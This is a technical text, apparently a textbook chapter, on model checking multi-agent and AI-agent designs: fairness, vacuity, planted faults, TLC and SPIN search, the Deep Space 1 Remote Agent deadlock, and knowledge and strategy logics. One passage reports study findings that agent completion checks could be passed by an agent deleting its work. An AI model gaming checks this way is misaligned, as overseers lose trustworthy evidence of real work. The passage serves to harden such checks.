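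Fairness assumptions are easy to get wrong. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) had four language models write TLA+ models of real systems. The TLA+ models violated 41.9% of the liveness properties and 8.3% of the safety properties. For a spinlock, a lock that waiting threads test repeatedly, 68 of the 70 liveness violations came from fairness assumptions. In 42 of the 68, the assumption was too broad, for example a single assumption covering all steps together. Such an assumption is satisfied as long as some step keeps happening, so one thread can test the lock forever while the thread holding it never releases it. Language models have improved a great deal since, so the kinds of mistake are more informative than the rates.

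### When liveness rejects a sound design

Suppose one agent writes drafts and another reviews them. The property "the reviewer eventually approves a draft" fails, because the reviewer may keep finding problems. Strong fairness for the approval step would make it pass, but only by assuming that the reviewer cannot keep rejecting drafts forever. Xia leaves liveness out of TraceFix for this reason, arguing that requiring guaranteed termination would reject correct protocols. The argument is sound for guaranteed termination, but without any liveness checks, TraceFix cannot detect agents that exchange messages forever without making progress, or one agent that waits indefinitely while the others proceed.

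Often a weaker requirement is what people wanted anyway:

G (submitted → F (approved ∨ returned))

A reviewer who returns every draft satisfies this property, while one who stops replying does not. Designers can add `AG EF approved` to check that approval always remains possible.

If they can estimate how often the reviewer approves, they can also use probability. With a 30% chance of approval in each round, P≥1 [F approved] is true because the run with endless rejections, though it still exists, has probability zero. After ten rounds, only about 3% of runs lack an approval. This assumes that the chance stays the same after each rejection, but a language model that rejects the first draft may well reject the next nine for the same reason.

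Alternatively, the designer can change the protocol so that the strong requirement becomes true. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) does this for a knowledge base that agents maintain together. Each entry must eventually become permanently active, be replaced by a newer entry, or leave the knowledge base. Timeouts prevent entries from getting stuck, and limits on disputes and resubmissions prevent endless cycles. The drawback is that nobody can dispute an entry after its last permitted dispute, even if they later find an error.

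### Requirements that no design can meet

Requirements can contradict one another. Suppose one user wants each of two sellers to sell a lamp eventually, and another wants the market to sell only one lamp in total. No design can satisfy both, but each failed check produces a counterexample that looks like a design fault, so a team could spend days trying to fix a design that isn't at fault. To find the contradiction, engineers can check the negation of the combined requirements against a model that allows every conceivable run. If the negation is true on every run, no run can meet the requirements. Engineers can do this check as soon as the requirements are written, because it doesn't need a design.

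Other requirements are consistent but unrealisable, meaning that no system can guarantee them because the outcome depends partly on someone else. "The seller answers every request with an offer" and "every offer leads to a sale" can both hold if the buyer is willing, but no seller can satisfy both if the buyer always refuses. A tool can check for this by treating the problem as a game and searching for a strategy that works whatever the environment does, but in the worst case the time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. A quicker check is to ask, for every "eventually", who can make it happen. The ticket policy passes this check if the agent can always escalate, but "resolve every ticket" might fail it.

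Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous than contradictory requirements because they make every property pass. Suppose a designer assumes that some buyer eventually makes a request, while the admission rules let in only sellers. No run fits both, so the checker has nothing to examine and accepts any formula. A quick test is to check the formula "false", which passes only if no run satisfies the assumptions.

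### Vacuous passes

Sometimes there are plenty of runs, but the situation the property describes never arises in them, so the result is a vacuous pass. With only sellers in the agora and no assumption about buyers, nobody makes a request and so nobody makes an offer. "Every offer is eventually answered" is then true but useless.

The simplest way to detect one is to check whether the triggering event can occur. Here the designer checks EF offer(*S*) and expects a path as evidence. A more general method looks for parts of the formula that make no difference. A part makes no difference if the model still satisfies the formula whatever one puts in its place, and a pass is vacuous if the formula contains such a part. Nobody has to try every replacement, because one extreme value is enough. In the offer formula, replacing "accept(*S*) ∨ reject(*S*)" with "false" gives the hardest version to satisfy:

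G (offer(*S*) → false), which is the same as G ¬offer(*S*)

If the model also satisfies this, it contains no offers from *S*. Replacing the trigger with "true" gives GF (accept(*S*) ∨ reject(*S*)), which means that answers keep coming whether or not anyone makes an offer. It is less alarming if the model satisfies this second formula, because a run of completely random states would satisfy it with probability 1 but the first with probability 0.

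Beer and colleagues (1997), who verified hardware at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, reported that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design. In their experience, these passes always revealed a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of the surroundings. The 20% figure comes from one group's work on hardware and may not carry over to agents. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues later noted in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not regard every vacuity as a problem. Still, the check takes one extra run per formula and seems worth making even if the true rate is much lower.

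Requirements can also make one another vacuous before any model exists. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* addresses this problem. For example, if one rule forbids sellers from offering below list price, another rule about who must approve such offers can never apply. Researchers who studied more than 200 requirements from ten automotive components at Bosch found one such vacuity, though their tool could not handle one of the components.

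### Planted faults

A property can pass when it should fail, even if its trigger is reachable. For example, a single unreviewed draft passes Agentproof's email rule. Checking the trigger doesn't expose this flaw, because drafts do occur. An engineer can find it by planting a fault, in this case a workflow that sends one draft without review, and seeing whether the check reports a violation.

For the repaired agora, the natural fault to introduce is removing the condition that *O* must be empty before the buyer moves to w4. The checker should then report a run with a request, an offer and two silent steps. If it reports nothing, the formula may refer to the wrong message, or the fairness assumption may be ruling out the run.

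*RECEIPT* (2026) applies this method to a protocol for a language-model agent that sends commands to a running program, which may exit between any two steps. With the protocol's rules in place, two model checkers found no violation of its seven properties. Without the rules, the protocol violated five of them. The other two held either way, so this experiment alone doesn't show that they can fail. The checkers also confirmed that the rules still allowed wanted behaviour, such as replying to a live program, and so didn't prevent violations merely by stopping the agent from doing anything.

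*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses planted faults to test hand-written checks that decide whether an agent has finished its work. These checks are ordinary programs, not temporal formulas, but they can pass vacuously in the same way. In 57 agent loops from the researchers' own catalogue, 47 checks passed when the thing they checked was missing, so an agent could pass by deleting its work. One check meant to catch invented legal citations built its search pattern from the list of known references, so it never looked at an invented case from a series of law reports that didn't appear in that list.

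After repairing the checks, the researchers planted 209 destructive faults, and the checks wrongly accepted none. But they had used the same collection of faults to guide the repairs. When they planted a new kind of fault without changing the checks, the checks accepted 23.3% of them. A design team would therefore benefit from holding back some planted faults until its formulas are final.

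## Searching every reachable state

A formula such as "every offer is eventually answered" applies to every run of a model, and a model that can repeat itself has infinitely many runs. A model checker can still test the formula because all of those runs pass through a finite number of states. Explicit-state model checking visits the states one at a time and stores each one. Pelanek (2008) describes the method as a brute-force traversal and still considered it the best approach for communication protocols and software at that time.

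### The queue and the record

Yu, Manolios and Lamport (1999), in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications*, explain how this works in TLC, the model checker they wrote for TLA+. TLC keeps a record of every state it has found, and a queue of the states whose next steps it has yet to explore. The search runs as follows:

1. Compute every initial state, test it against the invariants, and put it in both the record and the queue.
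2. Take the state at the front of the queue and compute every state that one further step can lead to. If there is none, report a deadlock.
3. Look up each of these next states in the record, and skip those already there.
4. Test each new state against the invariants. If one fails, report a violation.
5. Otherwise add the new state to the record, with a pointer to the state it came from, and to the end of the queue.
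6. Go back to step 2 until the queue is empty.

When the queue is empty, the search has tested every reachable state. If the search finds a violation before then, it follows the pointers back to an initial state, and the states on that path form the counterexample. No shorter counterexample exists, because the queue puts all states one step from the start ahead of those two steps away, and so on. Yu and colleagues guarantee the shortest counterexample only when a single thread searches, since several threads can process states slightly out of order.

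The search ends only if the number of states is finite. A TLA+ specification often allows any number of agents and message queues of any length, so the user chooses bounds, such as three agents and at most three messages per queue. TLC still checks the first state that exceeds the message limit, but it doesn't continue from there.

To save memory, TLC records each state only as a 64-bit fingerprint, a number computed from the state's contents. If two different states shared a fingerprint, TLC would skip the second and might miss an error reachable through it. If fingerprints behave like random numbers, the chance of any such collision is about 4 in a million for a search of 12 million states and about 2% for 900 million, which most users can probably accept.

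### Two agents and two locks

Agents P and Q both need locks A and B, which might protect two files that each agent wants to edit. An agent takes one lock at a time, and only when that lock is free. P takes A and then B, while Q takes B and then A. Once an agent holds both locks, it releases them in a single step and finishes.

Two digits are enough to describe a state, the first for P and the second for Q. A 0 means that the agent hasn't started, 1 that it holds its first lock, 2 that it holds both, and 3 that it has finished. The search starts from 00:

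| State taken from the queue | Next states | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10, 01 | 10, 01 |
| 10 | 20, 11 | 01, 20, 11 |
| 01 | 11 (already recorded), 02 | 20, 11, 02 |
| 20 | 30 | 11, 02, 30 |
| 11 | None | The search stops |

In state 11, P holds A and needs B, while Q holds B and needs A, so neither can move. The pointers lead from 11 to 10 and then to 00, so the counterexample has two steps: P takes A, then Q takes B. The search had recorded only seven states when it found the deadlock, and would find 13 in all if it continued. Two digits with four values each allow 16 combinations, but 12, 21 and 22 would require both agents to hold the same lock.

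If Q takes the locks in the same order as P, A before B, state 11 also becomes impossible, because both agents would be holding A. That leaves 12 reachable states, none of which is a deadlock, because whichever agent takes A first will finish before the other can take either lock. The same rule works for any number of agents, but showing this requires a proof, because a search covers only the number of agents in the model.

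State 33 also has no next state, because both agents have finished, so TLC would report it as a deadlock. It's better to add a step that lets finished agents stay in 33 forever than to switch off deadlock detection, because TLC would then miss the deadlock in state 11.

The search also tests the invariant "no two agents hold the same lock" in each state, and the invariant holds in both versions. To confirm that this test can fail, the designer might plant a fault in the first version that lets Q take A without checking that it is free. State 11 then leads to 12, in which both agents hold A, and the search reports a violation after three steps.

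### Runs that go round in circles

The designer could instead keep the opposite orders but change the agents so that one holding a lock puts it back and tries again if the other lock is taken. The model still has 13 states, but two steps now lead out of state 11, so the search reports no deadlock. The agents may still never finish, because from state 11 P can put A back and take it again, then Q can do the same with B, and they are back in state 11.

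Every state in this run is harmless, so checking states one by one won't expose the problem. The property "both agents eventually finish" fails only over an infinite run. But if a finite model violates such a property, it has a violating run that reaches some state and then repeats a cycle through that state forever. A checker therefore has to look for cycles and distinguish those that violate the property from those that don't.

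*The Model Checker SPIN* (Holzmann, 1997) describes the standard method. The tool negates the property to get a formula that describes the runs that violate it, then translates that formula into a Büchi automaton. The automaton reads an infinite run state by state and accepts the run if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. For the two agents, the negated property is "at no point have both finished". Its automaton needs only one state, an accepting one, where it can stay as long as the model isn't in state 33.

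The automaton for an unanswered offer has two states, "watching" and "unanswered", and only "unanswered" is accepting. The automaton starts in "watching", may move to "unanswered" when seller *S* makes an offer, and can stay there only while no answer arrives. It therefore accepts exactly the runs in which some offer from *S* never gets an answer.

The checker then runs the model and the automaton together, searching pairs of a model state and an automaton state. SPIN does this with two nested searches. The outer search finds accepting pairs reachable from the start, and the inner search looks for a path from an accepting pair back to itself. If it finds one, the path from the start to that pair and the cycle together form the counterexample.

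For the agents that put their locks back, the path is 00, 10, 11. The shortest cycle from there involves only P, which puts A back and takes it again. A fairness assumption that forces Q to act would exclude this cycle, but not the longer one in which the agents take turns. Strong fairness for taking the second lock would exclude both cycles, because that lock repeatedly becomes free. But this assumes that the agents' timing will eventually let an agent take both locks, which is what the designer wanted to find out.

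According to Holzmann, checking a simple liveness property takes up to twice as long as checking a safety property and needs hardly any more memory. A complicated formula can take much longer, since in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the number of temporal operators, but useful formulas rarely have more than two or three. Working with the negated property also helps, because there are no pairs to search if no run of the model even begins to look like a violation.

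Liveness checking has practical drawbacks. TLA+'s *Codebase Architecture Walkthrough* warns that by default TLC may not find the shortest counterexample to a liveness property, and a long cycle is hard to read. In *Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+*, Lamport, Matthews and colleagues report on several industrial projects in which they wrote liveness properties into the specifications but didn't check them.

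### How the number of states grows

If each of *n* agents can be in one of *k* conditions, the model can have up to *k*ⁿ states. With four conditions each, 10 agents can produce about a million states, and 20 agents can produce about a trillion. A message queue that holds up to three messages of five kinds can have 156 different contents (1 + 5 + 25 + 125), so two such queues can multiply the number of states by more than 24,000.

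The reachable states are usually only a fraction of these. If *n* agents all take lock A before lock B, at most one of them can hold any lock at a time, and each of the others has either not started or finished. This gives (*n* + 1) × 2ⁿ reachable states, which is 12 for two agents, 11,264 for ten and about 22 million for 20. The number grows more slowly than in the worst case but still exponentially, so a faster computer can handle only a few more agents.

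Lamport and colleagues ran into this limit with cache-coherence protocols, the rules that keep several processors' copies of the same memory consistent. For the EV7 processor, the largest model they could feasibly check had three processors, one cache line (the smallest block of memory a processor copies) and two possible data values. This model had about 12 million states, which at first took TLC several days to check. The largest search TLC had completed by 2002 covered about 900 million states.

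Modeling three processors was enough to be useful. The EV7 specification contained about 70 errors, apart from simple slips, and TLC found about 90% of them. Most came from translating the informal design documents into TLA+, but five were errors in the design or the implementation. TLC exposed one of the five directly, and engineers found the other four by feeding its counterexamples into a hardware simulator.

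By contrast, the protocol for an earlier processor, the EV6, had a bug that required at least four processors, two memory locations and more than 15 messages. Lamport and colleagues found it while writing a proof by hand, and believe that no exhaustive search could have handled a model of that size. The interesting cases in a later protocol, for Intel's Itanium, also seemed to need four processors, and that model was too large to search. They used TLC to generate random runs instead, which is a form of testing and can't show that errors are absent.

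### Visiting fewer states

Partial-order reduction avoids exploring different orders of steps that don't affect one another. Suppose ten sellers each update a private price list once. They can do so in 3,628,800 orders, which pass through 1,024 different states. If the property doesn't depend on which seller has updated, the checker can pick one order and visit 11 states. Holzmann reports that the reduction turned exponential growth into linear growth in the best case, an algorithm by which processes in a ring elect a leader. More typically, it saves 10% to 90% of the memory and time. It helps little when agents all compete for the same lock, because the order of their steps then matters.

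Symmetry reduction does help with those. If all the agents follow the same rules and the property treats them alike, it makes no difference which agent holds the lock, so the checker can store one state for each group of states that differ only in the agents' names. In the same-order lock example, this reduces 12 states to seven for two agents, and 11,264 states to 31 for ten agents. TLC supports this, but the user has to specify which agents are interchangeable.

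Other savings come from how the tool stores states. Each process usually has only a few distinct local states, and most global states are different combinations of them. SPIN can therefore store each local state once and refer to it by a short index, which typically saves 60% to 80% of the memory. For models that are still too large, it has a mode that keeps only two bits per state. In one protocol with about 427,000 states, this mode reached nearly all of them with 1% of the memory that a full search would need. Any violation it finds is real, but finding none proves nothing, because the search may have skipped states.

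SPIN's users can also mark a series of steps as indivisible, so that no other agent can act between them. Holzmann points out that users then have to show by other means that this doesn't hide an error. The danger is real because many ordering faults consist of one agent acting between two steps of another.

Symbolic model checking handles whole sets of states at once. For ten agents, the formula "no agent has finished" describes 59,049 of the roughly one million combinations, and the tool can store the formula instead of the list. The tool starts with a formula for the initial states, extends it to cover everything reachable in one more step, and repeats this until the set stops growing. The check of the agora scene built its forward set the same way, but by listing the states. Many symbolic tools store the formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes-or-no tests.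 The size of these graphs can depend heavily on the order of the tests, and a bad order may use more memory than listing the states.

Another approach gives the problem to a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The tool picks a number of steps *k* and writes a formula stating that *s*₀ is an initial state, that each state leads to the next, and that one of them is bad:

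Init(*s*₀) ∧ Next(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ Next(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ (Bad(*s*₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(*s*ₖ))

Any solution is a counterexample. For the two agents with opposite orders, the formula has no solution when *k* is 1. When *k* is 2, the solver can return the run 00, 10, 11. The method is good at finding errors, but finding none rules out only counterexamples of up to *k* steps. A search limited to 34 steps would have missed the DynamoDB bug, whose shortest counterexample had 35. In the lock example, six steps are enough to reach every state, so *k* = 6 would be sufficient to rule out errors, but for a large model a sufficient *k* may not be known.

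Yu and colleagues had TLC represent states explicitly partly because this seemed to work at least as well as symbolic methods for systems whose parts run at their own speeds, which include most multi-agent systems. Lamport and colleagues acknowledged that symbolic tools do better on many problems. Engineers can now use both approaches with TLA+. *Specifying and Verifying Algorithms in TLA+*, a summer-school course by Merz (2025), lists the original TLC paper and a 2019 paper on a symbolic checker.

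Some valuable models need none of this. Holzmann describes an operating system in which a client process goes to sleep when a resource is unavailable, and a server process is supposed to wake it. The developers had found that a client could sleep forever, and had proposed a fix. SPIN showed within seconds that the fix didn't work. A client that had just woken up checked the resource again without first taking back the lock that protected it, so it could still miss its next wake-up. Holzmann thinks such a problem can occupy experienced designers for weeks. The model had at most 300 states, and the whole exercise takes about an hour.

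### The Remote Agent before its flight

A very similar fault occurred in space aboard NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, launched in October 1998. The probe carried an AI program called the Remote Agent. Ground controllers gave it goals, such as photographing certain asteroids, and it planned the work and issued the commands itself. To its operators it was a single agent, but its executive, the component that carried out the plans, ran many tasks at once, and these competed for the spacecraft's devices much as separate agents would.

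*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues modelled part of the Remote Agent's executive in SPIN in April and May 1997, while the agent was still in development. They worked from prototype LISP code, so the check came after coding had begun. They reduced about 3,000 lines of LISP to a 500-line model in SPIN's modelling language, with a small number of tasks.

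The model covered the part of the executive that prevents tasks from interfering with one another. A task that needs the camera on, for example, first locks the condition "camera on" in a table, so no other task can switch the camera off. A separate database records what is true on board. If the camera fails anyway, the table and the database disagree. A background process, the daemon, sleeps until either one changes, then compares the two and interrupts any task whose condition no longer holds.

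Havelund and colleagues checked two properties:

- **Release:** a task releases all its locks before it ends. They tested this with an assertion at the end of each task.
- **Abort:** if a locked condition stops holding, every task that relies on it eventually terminates, either by itself or because the daemon interrupts it. This was a formula of the form G (broken → F informed).

The two checks led to five errors. One violated the release property, three violated the abort property, and the fifth was a minor inefficiency in which some code ran twice. (The paper's abstract calls all five concurrency errors, but its detailed account applies that description only to the first four.)

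The release error was possible because the daemon could interrupt a task just as the task was about to release a lock. The task then ended with the lock still in the table. The programmers had anticipated interruptions and made sure that an interrupted task would run its lock-releasing code, but they had not protected that code from being interrupted.

One of the abort errors was a lost signal. To avoid missing changes that happened while it was busy, the daemon kept count of them, and went to sleep only if the count hadn't increased. SPIN found this sequence:

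1. The daemon wakes up, compares the table with the database, and finds no disagreement.
2. It looks at the count, which hasn't changed, so its next step is to sleep.
3. Before it takes that step, a condition fails on board. The count goes up, and the system sends the signal that would wake a sleeping daemon.
4. The daemon is still awake, so the signal has no effect.
5. The daemon goes to sleep. The task that relied on the failed condition carries on as if nothing had happened.

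The gap between steps 2 and 5 causes the error. Havelund and colleagues suggested closing it by putting both the test and the decision to sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that no other task can interrupt. If they had modelled the test and the sleep as one indivisible step to reduce the number of states, the model would not have contained the error, but the code still would have.

The searches typically covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took between half a second and 20 seconds. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and the verification took about one week. The team simplified the code by judgement, without proving that the simplifications preserved its errors, so they may have missed some. But every error they found in the model was also in the LISP code, and the programmers said they would probably not have found these errors otherwise.

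### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999, California time. At around seven the next morning, ground controllers noticed that it hadn't shut down the ion engine as planned. The spacecraft was in no danger and the rest of the Remote Agent was working normally, but the executive had stopped carrying out its plan. The controllers collected what information they could and ended the run with about 70% of the experiment's objectives complete.

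The flight team had found the cause by late Tuesday afternoon. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that a missing critical section had allowed two threads of the executive to wait for each other. The error had the same form as in 1997. One thread checked for a new event, found none, and was about to wait when the event occurred, so it missed the signal and went to sleep. In 1997 the error had caused an unnoticed failure, but here the second thread could continue only after a signal from the first, so both stopped permanently.

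The deadlock had not appeared in thousands of runs on the ground, or in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on the flight testbed. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) counts 580 problem reports over two years, so the testing was not careless. But 3,000 runs without a fault give testers only about 95% confidence that it affects fewer than one run in 1,000, and only if conditions stay the same. Havelund and colleagues note that timing depends on the operating system and on whatever else is running, which differed between the testbeds and the spacecraft. A model checker can reach a rare interleaving as easily as a common one.

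The flight team wrote a patch, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock seemed very unlikely to recur. That Friday the Remote Agent ran a new six-hour plan with the old code and completed the remaining objectives. It lost a message about the state of the engine, for reasons the team never determined, but this did no harm.

Meanwhile, the verification group had asked for the source code, and received it on Friday morning knowing only that the error involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. They spent the weekend finding out whether their methods could have detected it. Half the group read the code and, on Saturday, gave the other half about 700 suspicious lines without saying what they suspected. The other half built a small model of those lines in Java, in which the event counter ran only from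 0 to 2 to limit the number of states. A new tool called Java PathFinder translated the model for SPIN. On Sunday morning SPIN found a deadlock, which was the same one that had occurred in flight.

Havelund and colleagues call this a "clean room" experiment, and it shows how fast a focused check can be. The abstraction took about two hours, compared with 12 person-weeks in 1997. But people in both halves of the group recognised the pattern from two years earlier, which the paper says contributed greatly to narrowing down the problem. SPIN confirmed a suspicion about a small piece of code. Finding the error in the whole executive without that suspicion would have been much harder.

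The failing code belonged to a different part of the executive, and its programmers wrote it after the 1997 check had ended. The check therefore did not miss the error, and NASA did not ignore its result. The group's aim in 1997 was to try out the technology, and it had neither the task nor the resources to check all the code written later. A model checker's result covers only the model as it was when checked, and here programmers repeated a known mistake in new code that nobody had modelled.

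After the flight, Bernard and colleagues recommended using formal methods on the Remote Agent's basic components, particularly concurrent ones such as the executive. They expected this to be expensive, but several missions could share the cost because these components stay the same from one mission to the next, while the descriptions of each spacecraft change.

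## Checking what agents know, intend and can bring about

In the original agora, a buyer can collect an offer and leave without replying. The seller cannot distinguish this buyer from one who is still deciding. Temporal logic can express that the buyer has left, but not that the seller cannot tell. It also cannot express that a robot acted for the right reason, or that a seller can protect itself whatever the buyer does. Researchers have added operators for knowledge, intention and ability, and model checkers can check all three, though the amount of computation required varies greatly.

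### Knowledge and similar-looking states

An interpreted system describes each agent by its local state, which contains everything the agent has to go on, such as the messages it has received. A global state lists the local states of all the agents. Two global states look the same to an agent if its own local state is the same in both. Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, give the standard definition of knowledge on this basis:

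Kᵢ *φ* ("agent *i* knows *φ*") is true in a state when *φ* is true in every reachable state that looks the same to agent *i*.

Suppose each agent in the lock example with opposite orders sees only its own progress. When P holds both locks, the only reachable states are 20 and 23, in which Q either hasn't started or has finished. P therefore knows that Q holds no lock, although the two have never communicated. When P holds only A, the reachable states are 10, 11 and 13, so P doesn't know whether Q holds B.

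What an agent knows depends on the whole protocol as well as on what the agent has seen. By the same reasoning, when Q holds both locks, it knows that P holds none. The planted fault from that example makes state 12 reachable too, so Q no longer knows this, even in runs where nothing goes wrong.

Designers can combine the knowledge operator with temporal ones. For a seller *S* that has made an offer, the requirement that it should eventually find out if the buyer leaves is:

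AG (left → AF Kₛ left)

The original agora violates this, because the seller's local state stays at "offer made, no answer" whether or not the buyer has left. In the repaired agora the buyer must answer every offer before leaving, so the seller at least knows when its own offer is settled.

Groups can know things in several ways. In an example from Jamroga and Penczek, two robots push a carriage between three positions, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Robot 1 sees only the colour of the floor, which is the same at positions 0 and 2. Robot 2 sees only the texture, which is the same at positions 0 and 1. At position 0 neither robot knows where the carriage is, but they could work it out by pooling what they see. Logicians call this distributed knowledge.

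At position 2, both robots know that the carriage is not at position 1. But robot 1 cannot rule out position 0, where robot 2 would not know this, so robot 1 doesn't know that robot 2 knows. The fact is therefore not common knowledge, which requires that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If the design allows robot 1 to act only when it is sure of what robot 2 knows, robot 1 cannot act here, even though both robots have the information.

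This definition partly resolves Wooldridge and Ciancarini's complaint that nobody could work out what a program's beliefs were, because a tool can compute knowledge directly from the model. But it describes knowledge from the viewpoint of an outside observer who can see every reachable state, so P can count as knowing that Q holds no lock even if P's code never uses that fact. The designer also decides what each local state contains, and an agent whose local state omits a message has in effect forgotten it.

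MCMAS is a model checker for multi-agent systems. According to Lomuscio and Penczek's *Logic Column 19* (2007), its users list each agent's local states and actions, and give rules for which actions are available and how the local state changes when all the agents act. MCMAS then computes the reachable states and stores them as binary decision diagrams. To find the states where Kᵢ *φ* is true (agent *i* knows *φ*), a tool of this kind can take the reachable states in which *φ* is false, add all the states that agent *i* cannot tell apart from them, and remove all of these from the reachable set. The property holds if the initial state is among those left.

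### Checking the reasons for an action

In this sense, an agent can know only what is true. Belief-desire-intention programs, however, act on stored beliefs, which may be out of date. *A Flexible Framework for Verifying Agent Programs* (Dennis, Farwer and colleagues, 2008) argues that engineers have to verify why such an agent chose an action as well as what it did. A robot that does the right thing because of a false belief may do the wrong thing next time.

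Bordini and colleagues, whose tool tests an AgentSpeak agent's beliefs by looking in its stored list of beliefs, define the other two attitudes in the same way:

- An agent intends *φ* if *φ* is a goal of a plan it has adopted, including a plan that is waiting for a sub-plan.
- It desires *φ* if it intends *φ*, or if *φ* is a new goal for which it has not yet chosen a plan.

Once the tool has replaced each attitude with such a test, what remains is an ordinary LTL formula that SPIN can check.

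In their case study, robot r1 searches a grid of 25 squares for garbage and carries each piece to robot r2, which burns it. There are one or two pieces in random places, and r1's arm may fail to grip a piece up to twice. One of the six properties they checked concerns r1's reasons:

G (r1 moves to the next square → (r1 is not at r2's square ∧ r1 believes it is searching))

Without the belief, r1 could resume the search in the middle of a delivery. Model checking exposed a similar fault in an earlier version of the program. The plan for reacting to garbage had no condition attached, so r1 also reacted to pieces it passed while carrying another one.

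Five of the six properties passed. The researchers had thought the sixth was correct too: if r1 believes there is garbage on its square, then there will eventually be garbage on r2's square. In the counterexample, r1 delivers the last piece and r2 burns it immediately. For a moment r1 still believes there is garbage on its own square, but no garbage will ever reach r2's square again. The fault was in the property, not in the robots' behavior. The property would probably hold if its condition were that there is garbage on r1's square, rather than that r1 believes there is.

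For one property, SPIN searched 333,413 states in 66 seconds. Java PathFinder, which by then analysed compiled Java programs directly, needed almost 19 hours for 236,946 states. Dennis and colleagues later proposed a common layer for several agent languages, so that one checker could handle a team of agents written in different languages. To reduce the number of states, their checker checks an agent's state only after each complete round of reasoning. It would therefore miss a property that fails briefly in the middle of a round, though this may not matter. They had not yet measured how much time checking only after each round saved.

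In the property language of Bordini and colleagues, attitudes such as belief and intention apply only to simple facts, so a designer can write "r1 believes there is garbage here" but not "r1 believes that r2 intends to burn it". The method also needs a program with explicit lists of beliefs and goals. A language model has no such lists, so an engineer checking a language-model agent could check only what the surrounding software records, such as a list of open tasks.

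### What a group can guarantee

Suppose seller *S* has made an offer. The CTL formula EF accept(*S*) is true because the buyer might accept, but it doesn't express whether *S* can guarantee acceptance alone. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced in 1997, adds an operator for this. The formula ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩ *ψ* means that the agents in group *A* have strategies that guarantee *ψ*, whatever everyone else does. Thus ⟨⟨*S*⟩⟩ F accept(*S*) is false, because the buyer can refuse, while ⟨⟨*S*, buyer⟩⟩ F accept(*S*) is true.

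*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) defines the logic on concurrent game structures. In each state every agent chooses a move, and the combination of moves determines the next state. A strategy gives an agent a move for every possible history. The formula ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩ *ψ* is true in a state if each member of *A* has a strategy such that *ψ* holds on every run from that state in which they all follow their strategies. The operator is equivalent to CTL's existential path quantifier E if *A* contains all the agents, and to its universal path quantifier A if the set is empty.

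The algorithm works backwards from the goal. Let Pre(*A*, *Z*) be the set of states in which the group can choose moves that lead into the set *Z*, whatever moves the others choose at the same time. To find where ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩ F goal is true, the tool computes:

*Z*₀ = the states where the goal is true

*Z*ₙ₊₁ = *Z*ₙ ∪ Pre(*A*, *Z*ₙ)

The check stops when the set no longer grows. It adds a state only if the group can force a step from that state into the set. The backward check of the agora scene worked the same way, except that it added any state with an edge into the set.

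An example adapted from Alur and colleagues has two reviewers, *a* and *b*. At each step a reviewer who has not yet approved a change may approve it or wait, and nobody can withdraw an approval. The goal is that both have approved. For *a* alone, the calculation runs as follows:

| Round | States in the set | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both approved | This is the goal |
| 1 | Both approved, only *b* approved | *a* can approve now, and *b*'s approval stands |
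| 2 | No change | In the other two states, *b* can keep waiting |

The starting state, where neither reviewer has approved, is not in the set, so *a* cannot guarantee the goal from there. When both reviewers act as a group, the first round adds all the remaining states.

To check whether a group can keep a property true forever, the tool starts with all the states that satisfy the property and repeatedly removes those from which the group cannot force the next state to stay in the set. Suppose reviewer *a* wants to prevent the change from ever getting both approvals. The tool starts with the three states that lack at least one approval. It removes "only *a* approved", because *b* could then approve. It keeps the other two, because *a* has not approved in either and can block the change by waiting forever.

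Designers can use such formulas before they decide how any agent will behave. If ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩ *ψ* is false, no program for the agents in *A* can guarantee *ψ*, and the designers have to change the rules, the requirement or the group. If the formula is true, the calculation also yields a strategy, provided the agents can see everything the strategy depends on.

### The safe

An agent stands in front of a safe. Code 1 opens it in state *s*₁, and code 2 opens it in state *s*₂. One wrong try locks the safe permanently.

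| State | Enter code 1 | Enter code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ | Open | Locked for good |
| *s*₂ | Locked for good | Open |

If the agent can see which state it is in, it can always open the safe. The backward algorithm starts with "open" and adds *s*₁ and *s*₂ in the first round, because each has a code that works. The strategy is to enter code 1 in *s*₁ and code 2 in *s*₂.

Suppose the two states look the same to the agent. It must then enter the same code in both, a restriction that logicians call uniformity. "Enter code 1" fails in *s*₂, and "enter code 2" fails in *s*₁, so no uniform strategy opens the safe in both. Memory doesn't help, because the agent can't open the safe after entering a wrong code. The backward algorithm used in the ordinary ATL check would still report success, because it lets the agent use a different code in each state. A designer who relied on that check would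 get a strategy that the agent couldn't follow.

Even with uniform strategies, whether the formula is true depends on how it is read. In *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish two versions. In the objective version, the strategy has to work only from the actual state. "Always enter code 1" works from *s*₁ and "always enter code 2" works from *s*₂, so the formula is true in both states, although the agent cannot tell which strategy to use. In the subjective version, one strategy must work from every state that looks the same to the agent as the actual one, so the formula is false. A designer who wants to know what the agent can reliably do needs the subjective version, or can add an earlier state from which the environment picks *s*₁ or *s*₂. Any strategy from that earlier state has to work on both branches, so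 the objective version gives the same answer as the subjective one.

Memory would matter if a wrong code did no harm and changed nothing the agent could see. An agent that remembered its last try could enter code 1 and then code 2, but one without memory would keep entering the same code.

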